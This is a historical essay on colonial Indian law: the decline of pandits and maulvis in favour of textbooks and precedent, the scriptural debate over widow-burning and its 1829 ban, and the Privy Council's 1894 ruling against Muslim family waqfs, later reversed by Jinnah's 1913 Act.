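These books had an advantage over the translations because they recorded how Indian scholars of the time answered questions that people had brought to court. William Macnaghten was more open about his sources than most textbook writers. But as Guenther points out, his readers no longer needed the scholars who had supplied the opinions. A maulvi's answer about one family became a rule for any family that seemed to resemble it. Anderson notes that Macnaghten's principles gave a single rule where the jurists had differed. A later editor called his book on Muslim law "an indisputable authority", and Borroni and Seghesio write in *The Development of the Anglo-Muhammadan Law in India* (2014)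 that later textbooks copied his model.

Judges could also read one another's decisions. William Macnaghten helped to edit the printed reports of the Company's highest civil court at Calcutta, the Sadr Diwani Adalat. Around 1850 a London barrister, William Morley, indexed decisions from the royal courts, the Company's courts and the appeals to London in his *Analytical Digest of the Reported Cases*. His title page quotes a verse from Jones's translation of Manu that leaves cases not covered by any general rule to well-instructed Brahmins. Morley's readers would instead look up such cases in his digest.

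### The dismissal of 1864

The government abolished the scholars' posts by Act XI of 1864, saying they no longer had any practical use. By then this was partly true. According to the entry on "law-officers" in *Hobson-Jobson*, a Victorian glossary reproduced by Bibliomania, the pandit had practically disappeared from many districts long before 1860. The entry's author had asked old civil servants about this but could not discover how it happened. District judges sent their occasional questions to a pandit at the Sadr court instead. Muslim law officers had been less necessary since 1832, when a regulation let judges in criminal trials do without the fatwa by consulting a panel of local men or sitting with assessors.

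When the posts ended, people lost a reason to train for them. James O'Kinealy, a British judge, observed in 1870 that the government had taken away some of the last respectable jobs open to Muslims who did not know English. At the All-India Muslim League's session of 1910, Kazi Kabiruddin said that educated Muslims had given up studying the law because it led to no career, and that judges without muftis fell back on English ideas. He exaggerated the decline, since seminaries such as Deoband still trained jurists and many Muslims took their disputes to them privately. An Act of 1880 restored official qadis, but mainly to register marriages. Neither the jurists nor the qadis had a regular way to tell a judge that his textbook was wrong or out of date.

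### What a binding precedent is

In English law a judgment settles the dispute between the parties and gives a reason for the result. If the court ranks high enough, judges below it must apply that reason to later cases with the same material facts, even if they think it is wrong. In British India the Privy Council's decisions bound every court. The High Courts, which replaced the older superior courts from 1862, bound the lower courts of their own provinces but not one another. A High Court could reconsider its position by assembling a Full Bench, a larger panel than usual. Any judge could "distinguish" a precedent by showing that the material facts of the new case were different.

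Neither Islamic nor Hindu law had relied on binding precedent. Fatwas were not binding, and a qadi could decide a question differently from the qadis before him. Until the late eighteenth century, a pandit could propose a new way to reconcile conflicting texts, and if other scholars found it convincing, his book might in time become an authority. But the British courts recognised no digest later than Jagannatha's.

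Hanafi jurists already deferred heavily to the settled view of their school, which generations of jurists had come to accept. Precedent was different because its authority came from the rank of the court. Abdur Rahim, a Muslim barrister whom Guenther quotes, wrote that once the Privy Council or a consistent line of High Court decisions had settled a rule, lawyers had to accept it "even though it may not agree with a proper reading of the original authorities". Even a short student textbook, the *Students Handbook Of Mohammedan Law*, opened in its sixth edition with eight pages of case names.

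The dower question followed this path. In 1877 the High Court at Allahabad held that a wife could refuse to live with her husband until he paid her dower. In 1886 a Full Bench of the same court, in a judgment by Syed Mahmood, preferred the two pupils' view and ruled against another wife, and the High Courts at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay followed it. One Allahabad judge departed from it in 1906, but in *Musammat Hijaban v. Ali Sher Khan* the court later dismissed his decision as having no authority. A lawyer in that case pointed out that Ameer Ali, a former judge and the author of a leading textbook, had criticised the 1886 ruling. According to the text on Indian Kanoon, the judges answered that they could not ignore their own court's decision "on the invitation of a text book". In 1800 a maulvi could have told a judge that both views were respectable, but a century later only one of them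 could win a case.

### The books on the judge's shelf

In 1882 Muslim petitioners asked the government to appoint Muslims trained in Islamic law to sit beside the judges in cases that depended on it. The government consulted its courts and published the correspondence in 1886. L. H. Bayley, a judge at Bombay, replied that the proposal was unnecessary. He wrote that every English judge in India no doubt owned the Hidaya and Macnaghten's book on Muslim law. Courts in India and the Privy Council treated Macnaghten as "all but decisive". With these two books, Baillie's translations, and the reported decisions, he thought a European judge had "little or no difficulty in deciding any question of Muhammadan law".

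This shows what the judges read, but their confidence is poor evidence that they read it correctly. A judge who did not know Arabic would have seen no difficulty in a passage that Hamilton had mistranslated. Mahmood did not expose the error over pre-emption until three years later.

Other officials had better arguments. The acting judicial commissioner of the Central Provinces noted that the petitioners had given no examples of wrong decisions. He admitted that lower courts made mistakes in Muslim law but said they also made them in Hindu and English law, and that his province had too few Muslim cases to justify a special judge. The central government concluded that Muslims had no substantial grievance, because plenty of Muslim lawyers could explain the law wherever such cases were common.

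Lawyers, however, argue to win, and in a Shia endowment case at Allahabad in 1892, the two sides gave the court different translations of the same Arabic passage. Mahmood could compare them with the original and make his own translation, but his colleagues could not. The petitioners had asked for every court to have someone on the bench who could do this.

### Two rulings from London

In two decisions, the Privy Council limited how much a judge could draw from the old texts. In the first, *Aga Mahomed Jaffer Bindaneem v. Koolsom Bee Bee*, which the University of Exeter's *Catalogue of Privy Council Papers* dates to 7 April 1897, a widow from Rangoon claimed a year's maintenance from her husband's estate. She relied on a verse in the second chapter of the Quran that tells men to provide for their widows for a year. The Hidaya and the Shia work that Baillie had translated both denied widows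 this maintenance. The judges declined to reconcile the verse with these books, saying it would be wrong for a court to put its own construction on the Quran against "commentators of such great antiquity and high authority".

The ruling was quite orthodox. Most jurists held that the verses giving widows a share of the inheritance had replaced the one about maintenance, and few would have wanted English judges to reinterpret scripture. Mahmood wrote in 1885 that he was not free to read the Prophet's sayings differently from the recognised authorities. But the ruling applied to everyone who appeared in court. Muslim reformers such as Chiragh Ali had been arguing that the jurists' law was made by people and open to change as society changed, and that argument was now of little use to a litigant.

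The second case, *Baker Ali Khan v. Anjuman Ara Begam* (1903), was about whether a Shia could create an endowment by will. In the 1892 case, Mahmood had inferred from Shia texts that an endowment was a contract that required acceptance, and that one made by will failed unless it took effect in the founder's lifetime. The Privy Council overruled him, saying it was "extremely dangerous" to introduce new rules because modern lawyers thought they followed from ancient texts, when "the ancient doctors of the law have not themselves drawn those conclusions".

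Guenther takes this as a refusal to let Muslim legal reasoning meet new needs. He also points out that the Privy Council itself drew inferences from the Shia law of gifts and the Sunni law of endowments. Its main precedent was an 1836 decision that had wrongly applied Sunni law to Shias. His charge of inconsistency seems fair. But Ameer Ali thought that Mahmood had mistranslated key phrases and strained the law, so there was some sense in refusing to unsettle people's wills on one judge's new reading. Still, a jurist's new inference had once had to persuade other jurists, and the Privy Council replaced that test only with its own approval.

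### Lord Stanley's question

On 9 July 1897 Lord Stanley of Alderley, a convert to Islam, asked the House of Lords for a Muslim and a Hindu lawyer to advise the Privy Council in Indian cases. According to Hansard, his reasons were that Muslims had protested against the Privy Council's ruling on family endowments and that English courts already used expert assessors in church and shipping cases. He proposed Ameer Ali as the Muslim lawyer and a Mr Bhattacharya, who had written a commentary on Hindu law, as the Hindu one. He answered the objection that few people were qualified by reading out a Hindu correspondent's reply that "persons will qualify themselves" once the posts existed. This was a reasonable guess, since legal study had declined when the government abolished such posts in 1864.

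Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, refused. He did not believe that there was real dissatisfaction with the endowment ruling, and said that the government had no power to appoint assessors. He presumed that the Privy Council's judges were competent "to construe the English language", and the documents they relied on were English translations. Nobody in the debate asked whether the translations were accurate. Ameer Ali did join the Privy Council as a judge in 1909.

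### The case for precedent

Halsbury also argued that if the law changed whenever the losing side was unhappy, there would be "constant oscillation between one law and another". This was the strongest reason for following precedent. A family that wanted to know whether a will was sound could pay a lawyer to search the reports. When judges relied on scholars, the family could not have known which scholar a judge would ask, or which of two opinions he would prefer. Precedent also meant that two widows in the same position but different districts of a province ought to get the same result. And because judges published their reasons, a critic could find their mistakes, as Mahmood did with Hamilton's verb.

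Some people thought it was too late to reopen the law even if the courts had got it wrong. When Nelson, the Madras civil servant, demanded a commission on the Hindu law that the Madras courts applied, an opponent replied in a 110-page printed letter, predicting "extreme inconvenience and public mischief, not to say deplorable disaster". The prediction was exaggerated, but families had presumably relied on the decisions Nelson attacked when they bought land and divided estates.

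Precedent could also preserve regional differences. In *Lulloobhoy Bappoobhoy v. Cassibai* (text from Court Kutchehry), a widow made a claim to inherit that would have failed in Bengal and in the south. The High Court at Bombay found that western India had accepted a different interpretation, and the Privy Council upheld her claim.

Nobody seems to have counted how often judges overruled or distinguished earlier decisions on Hindu and Muslim law, but the Allahabad court did so several times in the 1880s. Besides the dower case, it reversed earlier decisions on whether heirs own their shares from the moment of death or only after the debts are paid, and it gave up the Calcutta view of pre-emption. Much of this depended on Mahmood, then the court's only Muslim judge, who referred such questions to the Full Bench. His chief justice later accused him of obstructing the court's business with unnecessary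 referrals. Islamic Law Blog's *A Few Concluding Remarks on Anglo-Muhammadan Law* (2020) finds that some judges at Allahabad applied Muslim law directly, some relied on precedent and others disregarded Muslim law altogether. Litigants there therefore got less predictability than precedent was supposed to provide.

A confident judge could decline to follow an inconvenient decision from another province. In *Sarabai vs Rabiabai*, Batchelor (1905) considered at Bombay whether a man had validly divorced his wife by pronouncing the divorce before a qadi and two witnesses in her absence. Her lawyer cited a Calcutta decision of 1878. Batchelor said that it did not formally decide the point, and that he could not have followed it if it had. He searched Hamilton and Baillie himself, complaining that one passage in Hamilton's translation was "encumbered with much confusion". He also gave weight to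 what the qadi of Bombay and his community accepted as a proper divorce, because "we are not in mediaeval Arabia, but in modern India". His ruling against the wife itself became a precedent, and the legal database that publishes it lists 23 later judgments that cite it.

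## How did the debate on widow-burning make scripture the test of tradition?

Sati is the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. British officials in Bengal allowed it until 1829, and from 1805 they tried to determine from Sanskrit texts which widows were entitled to burn. Indian reformers who opposed the practice and Indians who defended it also argued largely from those texts. The debate over whether to let women burn to death thus became a debate about what the Hindu scriptures required.

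### How many widows burned

Most of these widows burned with the husband's body. If he had died elsewhere, his widow might burn later with his ashes, his sandals or his turban. Very few widows burned at all. Yang (1987), in *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century*, uses an official death rate from 1824 to estimate that 250,000 Hindu women in the Bengal Presidency lost their husbands each year. About 600 of them burned, or roughly one in 400. He puts the share at 0.7 per cent even in Hughli, which consistently had one of the highest rates in British India. The presidencies of Bombay and Madras together had less than a tenth of the recorded cases.

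Many of the widows were old or of low caste. Of the 575 whom officials recorded in 1823, 41 per cent were Brahmins and 51 per cent were Shudras, the lowest of the four broad classes (varnas) into which the texts divide Hindus. Almost half were fifty or older, and many were poor. One woman in Bihar burned at ninety, 25 years after her husband's death. Yang thinks that for such women sati was partly a ritual suicide that promised escape from a miserable widowhood. Sarkar (2012), in *Something like rights*, suspects a harsher reason, that families had less use for women too old to work.

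The police reported burnings every year from 1815. In *Empire on Fire*, Abbasi gives a total of 8,134 for Bengal by the end of 1828, an average of 581 a year. The annual figure rose from 378 in 1815 to 839 in 1818, and Abbasi concludes that British regulation encouraged the practice. Some officials at the time thought so too. Lord William Bentinck, the governor-general who banned sati, wrote in *Bentinck's Minute on Sati* (1829) that official interference was generally thought to have given it "a sort of sanction".

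But the counts can't prove this. Police in 1815 were new to the task and probably missed many cases, since the Company had originally set up only one police station for every 400 square miles. The number of widows also varied with disease, and a great cholera epidemic began in Bengal in 1817. When the figures fell in 1828, Bentinck suspected that the police, knowing their superiors disliked sati, had either prevented more burnings or reported fewer.

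### "Legal" and "illegal" burnings

At first the Company's government refused to interfere. When the collector of Shahabad stopped a burning in 1789 and asked whether he had done right, Lord Cornwallis would not let him use force or his official powers. According to Sarkar, the policy began to change in 1805, after friends of a twelve-year-old widow in Bihar secretly told the police that her relatives were forcing her to burn. An officer found her stupefied or drunk, and the magistrate stopped the ceremony and asked for instructions. The government then asked its highest criminal court, the Nizamat Adalat, whether sati had a reliable basis in religion and whether the government could abolish it.

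The court put the question to its pandits. They answered that a woman of any of the four varnas could burn if she was willing, provided she was not pregnant, menstruating, drugged, below the age of puberty or the mother of an infant. Between 1812 and 1817 the government sent police and magistrates a series of circulars based on such opinions. A burning was legal if the widow met the conditions, and officers were to find out about burnings in advance and attend them to check that she did.

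The court soon had to clarify these rules. In 1813 the magistrate of Burdwan arrested ten relatives of a widow who had burned, leaving a child aged two and a half. The Nizamat Adalat told him to stop interfering on such grounds. He protested that 114 mothers of infants had burned in his district in 1811 and 1812, and that the new rule had already helped him dissuade five others. The court went back to its pandits to ask when infancy ended. They consulted the work of Raghunandan, a sixteenth-century Bengali jurist, and settled on the age of three.

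The pandits did not always hold people to scripture. The Jugis, a low caste who buried their dead, also buried some widows alive. In 1813 a pandit said that this was contrary to scripture, but in 1817 the court's pandits allowed it because the widows had shown exemplary devotion. British judges could be just as lenient. In 1822 the Nizamat Adalat heard the case of a girl of about fourteen from Gorakhpur who had twice escaped from the pyre. Her uncle threw her back after the first escape. After the second, he promised to take her home, wrapped her in a sheet and threw her into the fire again. When she tried to get out again, a bystander struck her with a sword. The court sentenced the uncle to one month in prison. One judge, C. Smith, wanted to excuse him because the girl had taken the widow's vow, though Smith had recently urged the government to abolish sati at once.

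### Manu against Angiras

Rammohun Roy, a Bengali Brahmin and religious reformer, published tracts against sati (widow-burning) in 1818 and 1820. Both are dialogues between an Advocate of the practice and an Opponent, who speaks for Roy. English versions appear in Roy's *Translation of Several Principal Books, Passages, and Texts of the Veds*.

The Advocate begins with verses attributed to ancient sages. Angiras says that a widow who burns will spend as many years in heaven as there are hairs on the human body, and that a widow has no other duty. Harita warns that a widow who does not burn will keep being reborn as a woman. Vishnu, a lawgiver who shares the god's name, lets a widow choose between the pyre and an ascetic life.

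Roy replies by citing Manu, who tells a widow to live on flowers, roots and fruit and practise austerity until she dies. Roy says this overrides the other verses, because the Veda calls whatever Manu said wholesome and the sage Brihaspati rejects any law contrary to Manu's. The Advocate answers that Manu never forbids burning, so a widow may treat it as an alternative. The Advocate argues that Manu likewise prescribes daily prayers and says nothing about calling on the name of Hari, yet Hindus do both. Roy points out that a person can say prayers and call on Hari in the same day, but a widow who burns cannot then live as an ascetic.

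Roy's other main argument is about motive. In her vow, a widow states that she is burning herself in order to enjoy heaven. The Upanishads and the Bhagavad Gita rank rites performed for a reward below the selfless pursuit of knowledge of God, which leads to final release. Roy concludes that sati is, at best, an inferior rite for people who cannot do better.

A pandit named Kashinath Tarkabagish published a reply, which Roy answered in his second tract. Brihaspati had ruled out "whatever law" contradicts Manu. Kashinath noticed that the phrase was singular and inferred that several lawgivers together could overrule Manu. Roy replied that the verse condemning a person who strikes a Brahmin is also in the singular, so by the same logic two men could beat a Brahmin without sin.

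Sarkar thinks Roy had "very poor cards" on these points, since he had to treat Manu's silence about burning as disapproval. Roy had a better case when he compared the texts with what people did. The verses describe a widow who walks into a fire of her own will. In Bengal, relatives tied her to the corpse, piled wood on top of her and held her down with bamboo poles while the fire took hold. "This then is, in fact, deliberate female murder," Roy wrote. Kashinath said the ropes kept her limbs from falling out of the pyre. Roy asked whether the ropes were made of iron, because an ordinary rope would burn through before she was dead.

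Along with Manu, Roy cited the Mitakshara, which allows burning only to a widow who prefers a small, temporary reward to final release, and Raghunandan, who took Angiras's "no other duty" as exaggerated praise of burning. Like the jurists Ellis knew in Madras, he read the old verses with a commentary.

The contest also gave people a reason to invent texts. In 1830 Roy complained that some defenders of sati were composing verses and passing them off as ancient, and he regretted reports that some of his own side had done the same. Even the Rig Veda verse that Colebrooke had published in the 1790s as authority for burning was doubtful. In the 1850s the Sanskrit scholar H. H. Wilson argued that someone had altered it, by accident or on purpose. The usual text has *agre*, "first", where the version that supported burning had *agneh*, "of fire". Wilson's *Essays Lectures on Religion of Hindu Vol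 02* includes a reply from Radhakanta Deb, a wealthy Calcutta landlord who had led the defence of sati.

### Why officials wanted a text

Besides the promise of 1772, an Act of Parliament of 1797 protected what families did under the law of their caste. Sarkar argues that officials therefore felt free to suppress a practice only if they could class it as superstition without support in scripture. They had used this reasoning to ban child sacrifice. Widow-burning had support in the texts, so anyone who wanted the government to end it had to show that the texts also condemned it or that the practice in Bengal was not the one they supported.

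In January 1830, Hindus in Calcutta who defended sati sent Bentinck a petition, which World History Commons reproduces in *Sati*. They wrote that their religion rested "on usage as well as precept" and that immemorial usage was as sacred as precept. They also objected to a governor deciding what the sacred books meant on the advice of men who had abandoned their ancestors' religion. They said only pandits, Brahmins and teachers of holy life should interpret the books.

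This was a reasonable account of how Hindu law worked before 1772, but it had little effect on officials in Bengal, who generally preferred texts to custom when the two conflicted. Roy agreed with them, and wrote that people could follow custom only where the texts gave no rule, because otherwise custom would also excuse hill people who lived by plunder.

Officials did not always require scriptural support for a law, however. In 1817 they made Brahmins liable to the death penalty. *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation*, published in The News Minute, recounts that Bentinck described this change as an open violation of the shastras. If the government could override scripture to execute Brahmins, it could presumably have banned widow-burning without citing Manu.

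### The ban

Bentinck's minute is largely about whether a ban would be safe. As governor of Madras, he had seen soldiers mutiny at Vellore in 1806 over what they took to be an attack on their religion. This time he consulted 49 senior army officers and five judges, according to the BBC's *Sati*, and concluded that the army would stay loyal. Many of his advisers, including Roy, wanted local officials to suppress the practice quietly. Bentinck replied that Parliament required him to rule by law, and that the British were now strong enough in India to act openly.

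He put the scriptural argument in the preamble to the law, Regulation XVII of 4 December 1829. The preamble calls sati "revolting to the feelings of human nature" and says that Hinduism nowhere makes it "an imperative duty" and prefers a life of purity and retirement for widows. That is close to Roy's reading of Manu. Under the regulation, anyone who helped a widow to burn was guilty of culpable homicide, even if she had asked for help. A court could sentence to death anyone who had used force or burned a drugged widow.

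Radhakanta Deb and his allies formed a society, the Dharma Sabha, and appealed to the Privy Council. Their lawyer relied mainly on the Crown's promise to protect Hindu usages. The Council rejected the appeal in 1832.

### Mani's argument

Lata Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the women who burned were marginal to the debate over sati, though historians long treated the ban as a victory for Indian women. In her account, British officials assumed that Hindus lived by their scriptures, so they asked pandits what the scriptures allowed and turned the answers into rules. Indians who wanted to influence the government had to argue from scripture too. Reformers said that the true tradition was in the oldest texts and that sati was a later corruption, while conservatives said that sati was part of the tradition. Both sides were defining Hinduism, and the British were also deciding how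 far they could interfere in it. Participants portrayed the widow as a victim to rescue or a heroine to admire, and hardly anyone asked what she wanted.

While regulating widow-burning between 1805 and 1829, officials collected opinions on menstruation, infancy and the proper treatment of ashes, all to ensure that burnings were done correctly.

Mani's argument explains official policy better than it explains what Roy cared about. In the last pages of his second tract, Roy stops discussing texts and describes the lives of Hindu wives. They clean, cook and carry water for the whole household, eat whatever the men leave, and put up with beatings and rival wives. He answers the claim that women lack understanding by asking "when did you ever afford them a fair opportunity" to show it. He ends by lamenting that men who see all this feel no compassion for them. It is hard to read these pages as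 mainly about Hindu tradition. Sarkar thinks they began a new way of writing about women in Bengal, though she accepts that such appeals could not have moved the government without the scriptural case.

Sarkar also disputes the claim that the debate left widows no better able to speak for themselves. Because the pandits required consent, police and magistrates had to ask the widow, in front of her family and a crowd, whether she wanted to die. Officials often ignored her answer, as the Gorakhpur case shows. But Sarkar argues that by asking, they treated a woman's will as separate from her family's, and that people later used the idea of consent to claim rights for women that neither the officials nor the pandits had intended.

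Major (2004), in *'Pious Flames'*, criticises Mani for treating ideas about sati as something the British imposed on India. She finds that British reactions also grew out of arguments in Britain about suicide, religion and the nature of women. The use of scripture wasn't purely a British imposition either. Vijnaneshvara, in the Mitakshara, and Raghunandan had weighed many of the same verses centuries before, but no government turned their conclusions into police instructions.

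The ban also saved lives. Yang finds that in districts with many burnings, the number soon fell to one or two a year. Officials stopped collecting systematic figures after the ban, so nobody can measure the fall exactly, but if the ban prevented only half the usual number, it saved about 290 women a year in Bengal. This supports Sarkar's complaint that historians who dwell on the harm done by colonial ideas have said little about the burning itself. It doesn't refute Mani, who doesn't defend sati and is writing about what the men were arguing over.

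### When the text was kinder than the custom

Sati is a hard case for critics of British rule, who often say that the courts should have respected living custom instead of old books. Large crowds watched the burnings and approved, local priests took part, and the petitioners of 1830 could truthfully say that the practice was old. A judge who asked only what people in Hughli did would have had to let it continue. Roy used the texts to challenge a custom that powerful people around him wanted to keep.

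The British didn't need a Sanskrit text to end sati. Sarkar notes that every other European settlement in India had forbidden it from the start, and so had the British in the European part of Calcutta. Roy's scriptural argument mattered so much because officials had committed themselves to following the texts. For years, they had also stood beside pyres and certified burnings as legal on the authority of those texts.

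Later reformers had to keep arguing from scripture. Manu, whom Roy had placed above every other lawgiver, forbade widows to remarry. So in the 1850s Ishwar Chandra Vidyasagar, a Sanskrit scholar who wanted to legalize widow remarriage, had to find a different authority and chose the sage Parashara. When reformers later tried to protect child wives from sex with their husbands, they had to admit that Parashara permitted it.

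## Why were Muslim family endowments struck down in 1894?

Officials in Bengal tolerated widow-burning for decades, partly because they thought they could not forbid what the religious texts supported. The Privy Council was much less cautious in 1894, when it held that the family waqf was invalid, although Hanafi texts clearly allowed it. A waqf is an Islamic endowment. The owner gives up his property forever, a manager called a mutawalli looks after it, and the income goes to the purposes the owner has chosen. In a family waqf, the income goes to the founder's descendants and reaches the poor only when the last of them has died.

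### What a family waqf was for

Islamic inheritance law breaks up estates quickly. Bikani Mia of Dacca had a wife, two sons and four daughters. If he had died without making arrangements, his wife would have taken 8/64 of his property, each son 14/64 and each daughter 7/64, and the next deaths in the family would have divided those shares again. A will could not have prevented this, because a Muslim can leave only a third of his estate by will, and under Hanafi law he cannot use even that third to favour one heir without the others' consent. *The Effects of Anglo-Muhammadan Law on the Indian Muslim Family Estate* (Vint, 2013) notes that many Indian Muslims had not followed the inheritance rules strictly, and that some families lost businesses and land when British courts enforced the rules.

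In 1874 Bikani was old and ill and about to leave for Mecca. He put his most valuable property into a waqf, with himself as manager. After his death, the manager was to pay 100 rupees a year to each son and 50 to each daughter and to the widow, spend 50 on charity, and always support one student. Each child's allowance would pass to that child's own children. Nobody could sell the land, and if the family died out, the income would go to the poor of Dacca. Bikani unexpectedly came home and borrowed heavily from the town's moneylenders, who then tried to seize land that he said he no longer owned.

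Hanafi jurists held that a waqf must end with a beneficiary that never dies out, because the endowment lasts for ever and a family may not. Founders usually named the poor. Muhammad al-Shaybani, one of Abu Hanifa's two chief pupils, thought the founder had to name a permanent beneficiary and could not keep any of the income for himself. Abu Yusuf, the other, let the founder keep the income for life. He also thought the word "waqf" already implied permanence, so the poor would be the final beneficiaries even if the founder didn't mention them. Indian Hanafis followed Abu Yusuf.

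### The deed of 1868

On 21 December 1868, two landowners in Bengal made a waqf of all their land for their descendants "from generation to generation", and after them for the poor, beggars, widows and orphans. They said they wanted to protect the property and maintain the family's name and prestige. They appointed themselves managers for life and barred the beneficiaries from demanding accounts or suing for larger allowances.

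For some years they signed papers as managers. In 1874, short of money, they declared the waqf revoked, and one of them then mortgaged and sold many parcels of the land. His sons sued in 1888 to recover the land from the buyers and to remove their father as manager. One son testified that before suing he had consulted legal authorities in Calcutta, who told him the waqf was valid, and the local court agreed.

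The Calcutta High Court reversed that decision on 24 February 1891, in *Abul Fata Mahomed Ishak v. Rasamaya Dhur Chowdhuri*. Judges Tottenham and Trevelyan held that the main purpose of a waqf must be religious or charitable. In this one, the only definite gift to charity would take effect only when the family became extinct "in some future age". The judges admitted that Baillie's *Digest* and Ameer Ali's published lectures seemed to favour the sons, but they preferred Hamilton's Hidaya and most of the earlier decisions. They also could not believe that Muslim law was meant to let owners shelter land from creditors and take back what they had sold at full price.

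The buyers had a real grievance, since they had paid a man who said the land was his. But the judges went beyond protecting them by holding that the waqf had been invalid from the day the founders signed it. That reasoning also applied to families that had never cheated anyone.

### Ameer Ali's answer

Ameer Ali, by then a judge of the same court, had a chance to reply in March 1892. Two women had endowed land and given about half the income to relatives and old servants, with part of the rest for religious festivals, travellers and the poor. A district judge called this a family settlement disguised as a waqf. Ameer Ali and O'Kinealy upheld the endowment in *Meer Mahomed Israil Khan v. Sashti Churn Ghose*. Ameer Ali wrote that the courts must understand "charitable" and "religious" from a Muslim point of view. O'Kinealy added that even in Scotland "charitable purpose" meant something different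 from what it meant in England.

Ameer Ali first cited the Prophet's saying that a pious offering to one's family, to keep them from want, is more pious than giving alms to beggars. In another saying, alms to the poor earn one reward and alms to relatives earn two. He then listed companions of the Prophet who had made family endowments. Zubayr endowed a house for his divorced daughter, and Arkam endowed one for his children without mentioning the poor. In his view, providing for the family was already charity, so founders named the poor to make a family waqf permanent, not to make it charitable.

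The High Court had now contradicted itself, so a Full Bench of five judges took up Bikani's case that August. The creditors' lawyer, Woodroffe, refused to discuss any book of Muslim law. He called the jurists' rules on family endowments "learned lucubrations" that had never been put into practice, and argued that such waqfs must be a recent invention because none had come before the courts until 1881.

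Ameer Ali was outvoted in *Shuk Lal Poddar v. Bikani Mia* (1892), but his dissent quotes a long series of Hanafi works that allow a waqf for descendants, including the Fatawa Alamgiri. He explained that there were few old cases because qadis and muftis had settled most of these disputes out of court until 1864. According to the printed report of one early case, the court's Muslim scholars had approved an endowment for "pious uses", and Woodroffe had built an argument on the word "pious". Ameer Ali checked the original record and found that the word was not in their fatwa.

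Ameer Ali had a much stronger argument on the texts, since Woodroffe cited no jurist on the other side. Ameer Ali's evidence about Indian practice was weaker. He cited opinions in Macnaghten's textbook on how to divide endowment income among descendants, but these seem to have concerned grants to holy men whose families kept their shrines. He also thought it absurd to suppose that Muslims had never used an institution their law books regulated in such detail. He was probably right, but he was inferring what people did from what the books allowed.

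### The ruling from London

The sons' appeal reached the Privy Council in 1894, and Lord Hobhouse delivered the judgment. Hansard records long extracts from it, which Lord Stanley of Alderley later read to the House of Lords. The judges thought that the Prophet's sayings might be excellent "in their proper application" but were too abstract to decide the case, and that Ameer Ali had described his precedents very imperfectly. Muslim law did not allow a man to make an ordinary gift to his family in perpetuity. The judges could see no reason why the same arrangement should become lawful if he merely said that he made it as a waqf, in the name of God or for the poor. They concluded that the founders had included the poor only to give the deed "a colour of piety".

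A Hanafi jurist could have answered the judges by distinguishing a waqf from a gift. Someone who receives a gift owns it and may sell it. In a waqf, the property belongs to God alone, and the descendants receive only the income. Perpetuity is essential to a waqf, though it would be a defect in a gift.

The judges' question makes more sense given English law, which did not let an owner tie up land for his family forever. Under the rule against perpetuities, an interest in property had to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner made the settlement. English landed families kept their estates whole for centuries, but they had to make a new settlement in each generation. Charities could last indefinitely, but they had to benefit the public and not the founder's relations. To a judge trained in these rules, a family waqf looked like a forbidden settlement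 disguised as a charity. Islamic Law Blog's *Abul Fata Mahomed Ishak v Russomoy Dhur Chowdury* finds an "uncanny similarity" between the principles behind the ruling and English inheritance law.

The Privy Council said it was applying Muslim law, and a resemblance alone does not prove otherwise. But its suspicion of the gift to the poor depended on assuming that providing for one's children is not charity, and Ameer Ali had shown that Muslim jurists considered it charity. *The Long Shadow of England's Privy Council Cast on the Islamic Law* (Abbasi 2016) connects the court's endowment rulings with attempts to standardise law across the colonies. *Orientalism, Colonialism, and Legal History* explores a parallel in Algeria, where French officials also attacked family endowments.

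In this case British judges overruled both old texts and living practice, although critics of colonial law often say they put the texts first. Hanafi jurists approved of family waqfs in their manuals, Muslims had made them since the time of the Prophet, and the founders' descendants wanted to keep this one. Yet three years later the Privy Council told the widow from Rangoon that it could not set its own reading of the Quran against that of the ancient commentators. Two cases are not enough to establish a pattern, but the judges clearly did not always defer to old texts.

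### The House of Lords, June 1896

Lord Stanley raised the ruling in the House of Lords on 29 June 1896, a year before he asked for Muslim and Hindu advisers to the Privy Council. His best evidence was Hamilton's Hidaya, which the judgment had mentioned. In the passage he read out, Abu Hanifa holds that a waqf is incomplete unless its final purpose is one that can never die out, for example when a man gives the income to a named person "and after him to the poor". Stanley said the judges had mistaken a legal technicality for false piety.

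The passage explains why the deed included the poor, but it doesn't settle the whole case, because its example is one person followed by the poor, not an endless line of descendants. To settle the rest, Stanley needed the works Ameer Ali had quoted. Few of these existed in English, though Baillie had translated the relevant part of the Fatawa Alamgiri.

Stanley also tried to persuade the peers that the Muslim idea of charity was not so strange. He quoted St Paul, who wrote that a man who does not provide for his own household is "worse than an infidel". He also reminded them that a London court had recently overturned a will leaving about £13,000 to the poor. He said people were pleased, because one of the dead man's relations was in the workhouse and two more were close to it.

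The Earl of Onslow replied for the government that the Privy Council had decided the case "strictly in accordance with the Mussulman law". He knew of no petitions against the decision and said that anyone who objected could approach the local government in India, which could introduce legislation. Lord Halsbury objected to Stanley criticising the judgment at all. He said that once the highest court of appeal had given a decision, "it becomes the law of the land". He advised Stanley to read and understand the judgment before commenting, and the House laughed. Stanley answered that if a decision made the law, he was entitled to ask the government to change the law.

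Halsbury had described binding precedent accurately, but his answer made Onslow's irrelevant. If the ruling was law simply because the Privy Council had made it, it didn't matter in court whether it agreed with the Hidaya. Muslims who wanted the old rule back would need a statute.

### Jinnah's Act

Asking a British legislature to pass a law on a religious subject was awkward. Mehmed Mustafa Khan, a lawyer whose letter to a Calcutta newspaper Stanley had quoted, thought it would be apostasy for a Muslim to propose repealing divine law by human legislation. But he was willing to ask for an Act confirming Muslim law where the courts had disturbed it.

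Muhammad Ali Jinnah, a Bombay barrister and later the founder of Pakistan, presented his bill in the same way. He won a seat reserved for Muslims on the Imperial Legislative Council in 1910 and introduced the bill in 1911. It became law, with amendments, as the Mussalman Wakf Validating Act, 1913. According to the official statement of its purpose, the Privy Council had paralysed Muslims' power to provide for their families, and the bill was meant only to "reproduce" the Muslim law of family waqfs "in a codified form".

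Section 3 allows any Muslim to create a waqf to support his family, children or descendants. A Hanafi may also use the income to support himself for life or to pay his debts. The final benefit must go, "expressly or impliedly", to the poor or to another permanent purpose that Muslim law recognises as religious, pious or charitable. Section 4 reverses the ruling of 1894 by providing that a family waqf is not invalid merely because the poor benefit only after the family dies out. Section 5 does not affect local or sectarian customs.

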